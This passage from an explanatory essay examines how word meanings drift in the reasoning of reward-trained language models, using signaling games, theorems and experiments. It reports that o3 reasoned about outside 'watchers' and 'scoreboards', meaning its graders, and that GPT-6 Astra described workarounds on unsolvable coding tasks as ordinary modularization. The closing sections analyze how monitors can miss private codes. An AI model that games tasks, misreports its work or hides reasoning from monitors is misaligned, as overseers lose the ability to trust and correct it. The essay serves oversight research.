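The fluency reward made such swaps rarer but couldn't rule them out, because "a punk sitting on a rock" is as grammatical as "a child sitting on a rock." On a separate set of sentences from talks, it raised the share of determiners (words like "the") that the network reproduced from 57% to 72%, but the share of nouns rose only from 38% to 39%, and the share of adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. When the reward also depended on how well the English matched the photo, nouns rose to 43% and adjectives to 33%, and Lee and colleagues saw no more swaps.

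### True sentences with a private meaning

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In structural drift, messages stop being grammatical. In semantic drift, they stop matching what they describe. In pragmatic drift, a person interprets them differently than the speaker's training partner does.

The game used cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. A speaker described one picture, and a listener had to choose it from a pair. Except in the first row below, the speaker had learned to write captions from human examples. The figures are for pairs of similar pictures, where chance is 50%.

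| Speaker | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward alone, with no English | 98% | 50% |
| Learned captions, with no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Learned captions, then trained on reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the caption model | 79% | 69% |
| Kept the caption model fixed and learned only to choose among its captions | 83% | 86% |

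Reward training made the speaker communicate better with its partner but worse with people. The last speaker avoided this problem because the reward could change only which of 20 candidate captions it sent, not how it wrote them.

Lazaridou and colleagues then restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When only the part that chose a caption could learn, human partners succeeded 92% of the time and the trained partner 88%. When both players' vision networks could learn too, the trained partner's success rate rose to 96% and the human partners' fell to 88%.

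In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the partner still chose correctly. The researchers suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker image. A monitor who checked the sentence for grammar and truth would have found nothing wrong.

### One reader, several tasks

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, worked out when a game with two signals ends in the wrong code. A sender sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue" to a receiver, who pushes a button. Let s be the probability that the sender uses the messages in their English sense, and r the probability that the receiver reads them that way. The chance of success is

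sr + (1 − s)(1 − r).

If both players improve in small steps and s + r starts below 1, they end up with the reversed code. For example, a receiver that follows the English meaning 60% of the time will unlearn it if its sender starts at 30%. A pretrained language model writes and reads ordinary words correctly nearly all the time, so its s + r starts well above 1. But this game has no spare signals, so it doesn't cover changes of meaning that leave success unaffected.

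Jacob and colleagues proved that adding a second task can prevent the receiver from losing the English meanings of messages. In the second task, the correct button for each shape is reversed, but the message "push red" keeps its meaning. Each task has its own sender, but both senders start with the same habits and share one receiver. Any sender habit that encourages the receiver to misread messages in one task encourages it equally to read them correctly in the other. These pressures cancel at the start, so a receiver that begins with even a slight preference for the English meanings will keep them.

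They tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which one network picks from 500 common human instructions and another moves the units. Training for wins alone raised the win rate from 30% to 66%, or to 77% when the second network also learned two variants of the game with different rules. They then checked how often an order to build one kind of unit produced another kind. Summed over all kinds of unit, the probability of building the wrong one was 2.98 after training on one version of the game and 1.98 after training on three.

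"Swordman" drifted toward "spearman" in particular, probably because spearmen are slightly stronger under the original rules and misreading the word sometimes helped to win. The payoff favored this change of meaning, so it wasn't arbitrary.

Jacob and colleagues also paired each executor, the network that moves the units, with an instructor that had only imitated people. The executor trained on several versions won 61% of the time, against 48% for the other. But both win rates were about 16 or 17 percentage points lower than with the executors' own instructors, so much of the difference between the two may come from that executor being the better player. The unit counts are more direct evidence about meaning.

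### Three theorems about drift

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) ask the same question about language models that reason in text. They compare reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to supervised fine-tuning. In the first, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks only the answer, and training makes successful outputs more likely. In the second, the model learns to imitate worked examples, including their reasoning.

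They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[KL(P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x))],

where x is the question, z the reasoning, y the answer, and P the distribution of what people would write. Nobody can compute P, but the proofs only need it to exist. Drift is large when the model has become very unlikely to write things that people would write, and infinite when it never writes some of them.

The first theorem is that a reward for answers permits unlimited drift. The proof constructs a model that always writes the least human-like reasoning available and then gives the best answer. Mixing more and more of that model into the original makes drift grow without limit, while the reward never falls. The theorem doesn't show that training causes this drift. The proof counts any sequence of models as a training run if the reward never falls from one to the next, and real training may never come near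 the sequence it constructs.

The second theorem puts a finite limit on drift under supervised fine-tuning. It assumes that every possible text has at least a tiny probability of appearing among the examples, so a model can't make any text too unlikely without imitating the examples worse. But the limit depends partly on how many times likelier a text can be in human writing than in the examples, and for long texts that ratio can be enormous. The theorem would still hold if the examples were in a private code, and the model would learn that code by imitating them.

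The third theorem is that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher reward. A model with the highest possible reward gives only the single best answer. People give other answers at least occasionally, so that model's drift is infinite. Any model under the cap could get a higher reward by behaving a little more like it.

### How much does a cap cost?

Sullivan and Koller conclude from the third theorem that preventing drift must hurt performance. But they grant that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, with no change in the reasoning text. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and people choose the right one 90% of the time whatever reasoning they write. A model that reasons exactly as people do, but is more reliable about the answer, would drift by these amounts:

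| Model's accuracy | Drift (nats, a unit of information) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| 100% | Infinite |

Drift grows without limit as the last errors disappear, even though no word in the reasoning has changed. A cap of 1.06 would limit the reward by only one part in a million. Sullivan and Koller say they haven't established how steeply the cost rises on real tasks, and they don't test this theorem experimentally.

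They argue that a change in the answers alone is still a change in language. On a problem that most people get wrong, typical human reasoning leads to a wrong answer. If a model kept writing that reasoning but answered correctly, it would have to be interpreting the text in a new way. That is true in this case, but the model could instead write the correct reasoning that people rarely produce. Its measured drift would then rise because it had stopped making common mistakes, even if every word kept its ordinary meaning. The theorem therefore doesn't show that better performance requires less readable reasoning.

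### Why training often stays close to the start

If many ways of writing earn the same reward, reinforcement learning tends to favor those that were already likely. Suppose a model solves a problem in plain English 8% of the time and in a private shorthand 2% of the time, and fails otherwise. If training keeps only the successes, in their original proportions, the model will use English 80% of the time and shorthand 20%. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) shows that this is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that removes every failure.

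They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a standard form of reinforcement learning ends at the perfectly successful model closest to the starting one. The assumptions don't hold exactly for neural networks, so they also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, without any penalty for departing from the original. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning changed the model less than supervised fine-tuning did and preserved more of its earlier abilities.

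Imitation doesn't have to move a model further than reward training, however. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, Shenfeld and colleagues chose examples as close as possible to what the network already did, and imitation then preserved even more than reward training. These results don't contradict the theorems about drift, which concern how far each kind of training could move a model, not how far it usually does.

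*Sparse but Critical* (2026) found a similar pattern word by word. After reward training, the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) were nearly unchanged at more than 80% of positions in many cases, and at up to 98%, even without a penalty. But a small average change doesn't guarantee stable meanings, since replacing "child" with "punk" changes only one word in a caption.

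Reweighting also requires the starting model to succeed sometimes. Sullivan and Koller suggest that when it can hardly do a task, training has to discover new behavior, and new ways of writing may arise by accident because the reward doesn't discourage them.

### An experiment on three small models

To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. They trained each model by reward and by imitation, five times each with different random seeds.

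They couldn't measure drift directly, so they measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models saw the fragment without the question and tried to guess the original model's final answer. A guess counted if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. In a second test, the guessing models were the same kind as the original and trained the same way, but from different seeds.

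The legibility figures below combine the differences at all ten cuts, so they aren't percentages. A negative figure means the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, counting the first or last answer | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
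| Legibility to other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to other seeds | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it often invented new questions after answering, and the scoring program checked only the last answer. About two thirds of its improvement under reward training could come from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their reasoning was harder for other models to follow. This fits the idea that unfamiliar tasks cause drift, but the evidence comes from only three models, of which only Qwen mostly improved skills it already had. Qwen was also the largest of the three and performed much better than the others at the start.

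The comparison is between imitation training and reward training, not between models before and after reward training. Imitation taught the models to write like the human solutions, which may have made their reasoning unusually easy to follow. Reward-trained models could therefore seem less legible by comparison, even if reward training did not make their reasoning any less legible than it was originally.

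Legibility is also an imperfect measure of drift. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), one of the sources for the test's design, notes that earlier work defined legibility inconsistently. Under the definition used in this test, text can score badly just because the calculation comes late. On a problem about DVD sales, the Llama model trained by imitation began calculating in its first line, while the one trained by reward first restated how many customers there were. Someone who saw only the first half of the reward-trained model's text would have less of the calculation to work from, even though the text was in ordinary English.

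Other samples look more like drift. One reward-trained Llama model wrote "the total cost of the dog" for a $100 grooming fee, and another sample contains "2 - 25 = 23" instead of "25 - 2 = 23". Sullivan and Koller present these as anecdotes.

The results for different seeds are what we would expect if each run of Llama and Gemma had developed its own habits of wording. But the reasoning could also be muddled, which would make it harder for every reader to follow. Testing whether each run follows its own reasoning better than other runs of the same model do would help distinguish these explanations. Sullivan and Koller did confirm that the models used what they wrote. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning about another question, the model's original answer became much less likely.

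### What can keep a model near its starting language?

The simplest remedy is to reward some visible feature of ordinary language. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, says that reward training on mathematics and code often produced a mixture of English, Chinese and Russian. An extra reward of 0.1 for staying in one language, together with some translated problems, largely stopped this without hurting performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites another case in which a reward for accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and an added reward restored it without lowering accuracy. However, Sullivan and Koller cite a finding by DeepSeek-R1's developers that a similar reward did lower performance.

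Someone who knows all the languages in a mixed-language text can still read it, so mixing languages isn't necessarily an arbitrary code. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that models reasoning in Chinese, Korean or Ukrainian drifted back toward the language that dominated their original training, so the direction was at least partly predictable. A reward for using one language, like a reward for fluency, can't detect a familiar word used with a new meaning.

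A more general remedy penalizes any departure from the starting model. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard objective as

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where R is the reward, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best model under this objective is the starting model reweighted by reward:

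π(text) ∝ π₀(text) · exp(R(text)/β).

If all correct solutions earn the same reward, they keep their original proportions. In the earlier example, plain English would remain four times as common as the shorthand for any β above zero. The penalty thus discourages changes in wording that don't affect the reward. But *Listwise Policy Optimization* follows other recent work in setting β to zero, which removes the penalty.

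In Lazaridou and colleagues' game, reward training reduced success with people, and such a penalty recovered less than half of that loss. The penalty applied only to the speaker, so the listener could still learn new interpretations. Researchers have also tried alternating reward training with imitation. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) starts this cycle from a model trained on human data, and reports that this approach preserved language better than standard methods and did better on the task.

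*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared the penalty with a method that makes the old language useful. A model and a frozen copy of its starting version write each solution together, and a coin flip decides which of them writes each word. The reward depends on the joint solution, but only the first model learns. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) introduced the idea on simpler problems. The frozen copy has much the same role as the second rider in the lantern game, who knows only the original dictionary.

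The model had 4 billion parameters and was trained on competition mathematics. Success means solving a problem at least once in four tries. The third column shows how much of that success remained when the starting model wrote every other step. The last column shows how unlikely each token of the trained model's reasoning was under the starting model.

| Training | Success alone | Share kept when working together | Surprise per token (nats) |
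|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 55.6% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| Reward only, stopped earlier | 53.1% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.001) | 55.2% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| Strong penalty (β = 0.1) | 50.2% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Writing with the starting model | 54.9% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

The weak penalty had almost no effect. The strong one made the reasoning more predictable but lowered success by more than five points, and stopping the training earlier made it equally predictable with a smaller drop. Writing together lowered success by less than a point, well within the margin of error. In this case, a model could stay closer to its starting language with no measurable loss of success.

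Training on reward alone caused only modest drift. The trained model's next-token probabilities overlapped with the starting model's by 95.7% on average, compared with 97.2% after training in which the two models wrote together. Jiao and colleagues caution that working well together doesn't prove that the starting model understands its partner's reasoning, since the starting model may correct errors or solve part of the problem independently.

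## What has happened to word meanings in the reasoning of widely used models?

Sullivan and Koller experimented on small models. Much larger, widely used models have also written odd things in their reasoning, but outsiders know far less about how companies trained them. The best-documented case is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

### Watchers and scoreboards

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) compared versions of o3 saved at successive points in one stretch of its reward training, before it had any safety training. Their post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, examines the model's reasoning in five test scenarios. In one, the model answers a private survey and then has to give a safety board a copy. In another, it plays a repeated game in which it can cooperate or defect.

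They tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". The model rarely used them early in this stretch but used them more often later, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as whoever might be grading or monitoring the model. Someone who read "scoreboard" in reasoning about a repeated game would naturally take it to mean the game's score, but it could refer to the system grading the model.

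Other odd words in the model's reasoning were easier to find, including "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes appeared in passages that had broken down into near-nonsense. A program can find such words by comparing how often they appear in the reasoning and in ordinary web text, then picking out the most extreme differences. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" don't stand out in this way, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual reading to spot them.

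The model that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied also used "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, and across the five scenarios it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety organization. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had already noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realized it was being tested but attributed the test to Redwood.

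These findings don't all show a change of meaning. The model reasoned more about oversight in general as training went on, and "watchers" can refer to anyone who watches, so the word could come to refer to outside graders more often just because graders came up more often. "Redwood" is a clearer case of a word used too broadly, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya break down its frequency by scenario, not by stage of training, so the habit may not have come from reward training. None of the labels looks random. "Scoreboard" is a sensible name for a grading system, just as "martini" was for a figure that looked like a martini glass. A reader who realized that a label had a special meaning could probably guess what it was.

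### Mixed languages

An earlier and more visible change was language mixing. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason by reward alone, without first having it imitate worked examples. R1-Zero did well on mathematics and coding, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts how DeepSeek dealt with this in its next model, R1. DeepSeek first trained R1 to imitate a large collection of reasoning, including some of R1-Zero's own that people had filtered and corrected. It then trained R1 by reward, with an extra reward for staying in one language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* points out that DeepSeek didn't measure how much R1-Zero mixed languages or which language it drifted toward.

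The language reward slightly lowered performance, a result that Sullivan and Koller cite. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters that also mixed languages. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model's language consistency held steady, its mathematics scores were about the same, and its coding scores were slightly lower. The test covered only one small model, so the effect on a larger one could be different.

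Mixing turned up again a year later. OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a report on the model's safety tests, gives figures from the testing organization Apollo Research.

| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% |
| GPT-5.2 (a version called Robin Alpha) | 0.012% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% |

The last figure is about one token in 180. The foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones, so a person who knew both languages could have followed them. They were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. Such a count measures only scripts, so it would miss "watchers".

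In a more recent model, short reasoning hinders monitors more than wording does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehavior than its predecessor's, mostly because it is shorter and more often empty or nearly so. On coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, Astra also often described its workaround as normal code modularization, whereas its predecessor more openly called it a way around the rules. Such descriptions are misleading even though their words keep their dictionary meanings.

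### Default or accident?

Schoen and two pseudonymous writers, 1a3orn and nostalgebraist, argued at length in 2026 over what these oddities show. One exchange followed a post in which 1a3orn questioned the common prediction that models will invent their own language because it lets them think in fewer tokens.

1a3orn gave DeepSeek V3.2 puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As its reasoning went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces and shortened the animals' names, writing "Dg" for "Dog". The shortened names can take more tokens than the full ones. "Dog" is one token for this model and "Dg" is two, and one abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the names were written out. 1a3orn concluded that the model was imitating people's hurried notes, which save keystrokes, rather than compressing its reasoning in response to DeepSeek's penalty on length.

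A misspelling in another sample supports this. The model wrote a Chinese character that sounds the same as the correct one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese by sound. Models don't type, so it most likely learned the error from human text.

This is good evidence that the shorthand came from people, but it doesn't rule out familiar words gradually changing their meanings. 1a3orn agreed that this drift is a separate possibility the post hadn't addressed, but thought it unlikely.

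Schoen argues that when the reward depends only on outcomes, word meanings drift unless something in training prevents it. Schoen compares this to private notes, whose shorthand changes over the years until nobody else can read them. Schoen doesn't predict a wholly new language, and thinks that measures that take little effort could probably prevent the drift. The evidence for drift is that o3's vocabulary was already changing before its safety training, and that DeepSeek had to correct R1-Zero's reasoning to make R1 readable.

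1a3orn and nostalgebraist think the oddities are largely accidents of particular training runs. In nostalgebraist's experience, reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families is much closer to ordinary English than o3's, although some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reward training. If o3's style were the default, another company that followed a simple recipe and didn't care much about readability should have arrived at it too. 1a3orn suspects that later OpenAI models learned from o3's reasoning, in which case their odd words aren't independent evidence.

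Neither of them says that models keep to tidy English by default. nostalgebraist thinks that success at the task only weakly constrains wording, which can develop differently depending on the starting model and the details of training. Signaling games with spare signals suggest something close to this, since the players can change their code but don't have to.

The disagreement would matter most for a model that starts out readable and is then trained only on outcomes. Schoen would expect its word meanings to shift whichever company trained it, unless the company took some countermeasure. 1a3orn and nostalgebraist would expect the results to vary. They would also expect odd wording to pass from a model to successors that imitate its reasoning, and 1a3orn expects it to fade as companies improve their training, because it brings no benefit.

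1a3orn at first suspected that the published samples of o3's reasoning were rare cases, perhaps one in a thousand. After another participant replied that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in web text, 1a3orn conceded that the odd words were very common.

Some of Schoen's evidence also no longer holds. Jose (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that R1, R1-Zero and a Qwen model often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the R1 part of the study with the same code, but with a different company running the model. R1 answered 100 hard science questions, and another AI model scored how hard its reasoning was to read.

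| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score (higher is worse) | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Fully correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The gibberish disappeared and the answers improved, so a badly configured server probably caused much of what had looked like a result of training. Jose found this convincing and accepted that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims, but still thinks Schoen's position holds up well without it.

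### Why readable reasoning proves little

A model's readable reasoning is evidence against Schoen's view only if nobody trained the model to write readably. For most commercial models, outsiders don't know whether anyone did. A company may reward clear reasoning directly, or have the model imitate clean examples before the reward training starts. The result could look the same as text from a model whose English never drifted.

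nostalgebraist objects that this makes Schoen's view impossible to test against any particular model. Odd reasoning confirms it, and readable reasoning can always be put down to a countermeasure that nobody disclosed. Schoen has a similar complaint about the other side, which explains each odd model by a different fault in its training, and only after the fact. Nobody used that approach to predict the foreign script in GPT-5.3-Codex. Both complaints seem fair to me as descriptions of the evidence: without the training details, either view can absorb almost any sample.

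Anthropic's Claude models write some of the most readable reasoning, but their training history is complicated. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic said it had stopped directly rewarding reasoning text as of Claude 4.5, but those models had first learned to imitate reasoning from earlier models that did get such rewards. Several recent models' reasoning also accidentally reached the graders in some training episodes. Schoen takes this as a sign that training pressure on the text kept Claude's reasoning readable, while nostalgebraist doubts that graders with no instructions about the reasoning would have had much effect.

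Outsiders can't assume that a company made a model's reasoning text clearer or more honest by training on it. OpenAI had o3 imitate examples of reasoning during its safety training, and Schoen reports that this seems to have caused most of the repeated fragments in the released model, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn that penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning may make the model better at avoiding detection.

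Some companies now disclose a little more. OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of reasoning text shaped GPT-6 Astra. That statement doesn't cover imitation of earlier models' reasoning, from which a model can also pick up a style.

### Where does "wait" come from?

Open models avoid much of this problem because their developers publish versions from several stages of training. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) used these versions to trace the word "wait". Reasoning models often write it before they reconsider a step, and many people thought models discovered this habit during reward training.

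The training history of OLMo-3, a fully open model with 7 billion parameters, points to an earlier source. Its data for mid-training, the stage between general pretraining and reward training, included examples of step-by-step reasoning.

| Stage | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| After mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Finished base model | 4.94 | 51.2% |
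| After reward training | 12.68 | 84.9% |

Reward training made models that already wrote "wait" write it more often, but rarely introduced it. Kou and colleagues also examined 18 models that didn't use the word before reward training. The training raised their accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of them still almost never wrote "wait". By contrast, 13 of 14 models that started without the word picked it up when they were trained to imitate reasoning that contained it.

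The effect of reward training on an inherited word depends on the recipe. When Kou and colleagues applied their own recipe to the OLMo-3 base model, "wait" didn't become more common. In another test, they taught a small model to use the word by having it imitate 512 examples, then gave it reward training. Use of the word fell from 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens to none in about three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41% to 78%.

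These results support 1a3orn's view that earlier data largely sets a model's style. They also show that reward training can spread or erase a word, and that two recipes can have opposite effects. They are weaker evidence about Schoen's main examples, because Kou and colleagues counted a known word, and such a count can't detect a change in meaning, such as "scoreboard" coming to mean the grader. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters and trained mostly on mathematics in English, so the results may not apply to a model like o3.

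Kou and colleagues tested whether "wait" kept its meaning by giving OLMo-3 partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error. Before reward training, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences of 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct steps. Afterward, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word's connection with errors became stronger, although they had predicted that it would lose that connection.

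A monitor could still misread the change. If one step in ten contained an error, the model would write "wait" after about 30% of steps, up from 23%, although it made no more mistakes than before. A monitor that treated every "wait" as a sign of the same amount of doubt would conclude that the model had become less sure of its work.

Having another AI model interpret the text doesn't reliably fix this. Kou and colleagues had two AI judges and a panel of people label which of 60 sentences revised an earlier step. By the panel's labels, the rate of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reward training. One judge's labels showed a similar rise, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it had labeled many sentences from the base model as revisions when the panel had not.

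## Can a monitor infer a code's meaning from behavior alone?

If the words in a system's notes may have drifted from their ordinary meanings, a monitor has to infer what they mean from how the system uses them. How much the monitor can infer depends on what it can see. Suppose a British officer in Boston knows the possible attacks, the possible defenses and which defense suits which attack, but not the lantern code. He keeps a record over many nights.

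### Four views of the lantern code

If we exclude codes in which either player does the same thing every night, four remain: the original, its mirror image, and the two in which Revere misreads every signal. The table shows what the officer would record under each, assuming the two routes are equally likely.

| Code | Lanterns only | Lanterns and defenses | Lanterns, defenses and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
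| Original | One and two equally often | One lantern, land defense | Land attack, one lantern, land defense |
| Mirror image | One and two equally often | One lantern, sea defense | Sea attack, one lantern, sea defense |
| Original, misread | One and two equally often | One lantern, sea defense | Land attack, one lantern, sea defense |
| Mirror image, misread | One and two equally often | One lantern, land defense | Sea attack, one lantern, land defense |

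The officer learns very little from the lanterns alone. If their number never changed, he would know they carried no information. Because it does change, they could carry up to one bit a night, but the record would look the same if the sexton chose the number by tossing a coin.

Once the officer also sees the defenses, he knows which defense Revere mounts for each signal. But a land defense after one lantern fits both the original code and a reversed code that Revere misreads, so the officer can identify the code only by assuming that it works. Under that assumption, the defense reveals the route, because each defense is right for only one route. The assumption is often fair for a system trained to succeed, but it is less reliable for a code that got stuck during learning. In Barrett's three-state trap, two equally common states shared a signal, but the receiver responded to it with one act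 more often than the other.

When the officer also sees the attacks, he can tell all four codes apart. If the players never choose at random, he can write down both rules after seeing each kind of attack once.

Even this record doesn't prove that Revere uses the lanterns. If he can see the harbor from his window, he may prepare the right defense whatever the sexton hangs. The officer can find out by climbing the tower and changing the lanterns. The same doubt arises with a language model, because its later steps still have access to the question. Planer and Godfrey-Smith give the example of animals that call louder when a threat is closer. Listeners might respond to the loudness, or only to hearing a call at all. Playing them a loud call when the threat is far away would help to show which.

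By tampering with the lanterns, the officer can also learn what Revere would do if he saw three, a signal the sexton never sends. To learn when the sexton would hang three, the officer would have to control the attacks instead.

### Measuring a signal's content

Real senders make mistakes and sometimes choose at random, so a signal usually changes the odds of a state without settling the matter. Skyrms gives a measure of this in *The flow of information in signaling games*. For a state s and a signal m, it is

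log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)].

The result is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if it makes the state less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. A signal's informational content is the list of these numbers, one for each state. Their average, weighted by P(s | m), is the quantity of information in bits.

Suppose the officer has watched for 100 nights, with 25 attacks by land and 75 by sea.

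| Signal | Land attacks | Sea attacks | Content for land | Content for sea | Quantity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lantern | 20 | 5 | 1.68 | −1.91 | 0.96 |
| Two lanterns | 5 | 70 | −1.91 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

One lantern raises the probability of a land attack from 25% to 80%, a factor of 3.2, so it carries log₂ 3.2, or about 1.68, bits of information about a land attack. The officer learns much less from two lanterns because he already expected an attack by sea. The same formula, applied to acts instead of states, measures how much an observer can learn from a signal about what Revere will do.

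For a simple code with visible states, a table like this is all the monitor needs. It can mislead in several ways, however.

### When nobody sees the state

A system's notes are often about its own unfinished work, which never appears in the record. Suppose a program adds a column of figures, starting at random from the top or the bottom, and halfway through writes *x* or *y* to note its direction. The monitor sees the column, the mark and the total. Both marks occur equally often with every column and every total, so their measured content is zero, although each carries one bit about the direction. If the monitor swaps the marks, the totals come out wrong, which shows that the program uses the marks but not what they mean.

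If the hidden result depends only on the question, the marks vary with the questions, and the difficulty is identifying the pattern. A monitor who has seen *x* after 2, 4 and 8, and *y* after 3, 9 and 15, might conclude that *x* means "even", but it could also mean "a power of two". The mark for 6 would distinguish the two readings, but a monitor who has thought of only one has no particular reason to check 6.

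### When different states lead to the same act

Suppose the sexton hangs two lanterns for rowing boats and three for warships, but Revere has so far sent the same men to the shore in both cases. An officer who sees only the lanterns and the defenses would record both signals as "sea". He could no longer predict the defenses from that record once Revere had a cannon and brought it out only for warships.

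The sender may also fail to distinguish two states. Planer and Godfrey-Smith discuss an animal whose eyes can't tell flies from harmless flying specks, so both produce the same signal and the same snap of the jaws. The signal's content is "fly or speck" when measured by frequencies, but "fly" when measured by the conditions for success, since snapping gets the animal food only when there is a fly. Planer and Godfrey-Smith see no need to pick one as the real meaning. A monitor still has to identify which one a dictionary records, and if every speck in its record happened to be a fly, the record wouldn't show that the two differ.

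### When the meaning depends on something else

Suppose the sexton and Revere reverse their code on even dates. Over a year, one lantern precedes land and sea attacks equally often, so in the officer's full record it carries no information about which is coming. Revere still reads every signal correctly. If the officer separates odd dates from even ones, he will find that each signal carries a full bit.

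Codes like this can arise by trial and error. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes a game in which the sender sees two features of the state, each with two possible values, and sends a message with two parts, each with two possible symbols. The game has 24 perfect codes. In eight of them, each part of the message tracks one feature. The other sixteen are "cross-cutting". In Chen's example, one symbol appears when both features have their first value and also when both have their second. That symbol shows only that the features match, so each feature still has a 50% chance of having either value, and the receiver needs the other part of the message to work out which.

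When Chen's simulated players reached a perfect code by urn learning, the code was cross-cutting about two thirds of the time, which is roughly the share of possible perfect codes that are cross-cutting. A monitor can avoid misreading such a code by tabulating whole messages instead of their parts. This is easy when messages have two parts, but a message with twenty two-valued parts has more than a million possible forms.

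Sometimes the monitor is tracking the wrong feature. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007) cites field reports on California ground squirrels, whose two alarm calls fit a distinction between slow and urgent threats better than the apparent one between predators on the ground and in the air. The squirrels sometimes give the "ground" call for a bird that is still far away, and the "air" call for a ground predator that is already close.

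### When the signal is rare

If a system uses a signal in one episode out of 10,000, a monitor that watches N episodes has a 0.9999ᴺ chance of missing it. The monitor needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the signal at least once. One sighting is little evidence of what the signal means, and a 95% chance of at least five sightings takes about 92,000 episodes. If a common word has a second, equally rare use, that use takes just as long to appear and is easier to overlook.

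A monitor that can insert signals can test how the system responds to a rare signal without waiting for it to occur, but the monitor has to know which signal to try.

### Is it a report or an order?

Lepore and Stone point out that even someone who knows the whole lantern code can't say whether one lantern is a report of an attack or an order to defend. Michael Franke, in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012), says the meanings that evolve in Lewis's games seem to be hybrids of assertions and directives. Huttegger argues that the simplest games have too little structure to separate the two.

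Lewis suggested in 1969 that the difference between an order and a report depends on whether the sender or the receiver has to deliberate. Vervet monkeys run up a tree as soon as they hear the leopard call, but after the snake call they stand up and look around before deciding what to do. Huttegger therefore suggests reading the leopard call as an order and the snake call as a report. In his model, the players succeed only if the sender alone deliberates in one state and the receiver alone deliberates in the other.

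Chen recounts the philosopher Kevin Zollman's objection that in the perfect codes of Huttegger's game, every signal still fixes both the state and the act. Zollman's own model has two receivers who must do different things. Suppose Revere should guard the bridge and a second rider the shore in a land attack, and they should trade places in a sea attack. The sexton can send them the same signal or different ones.

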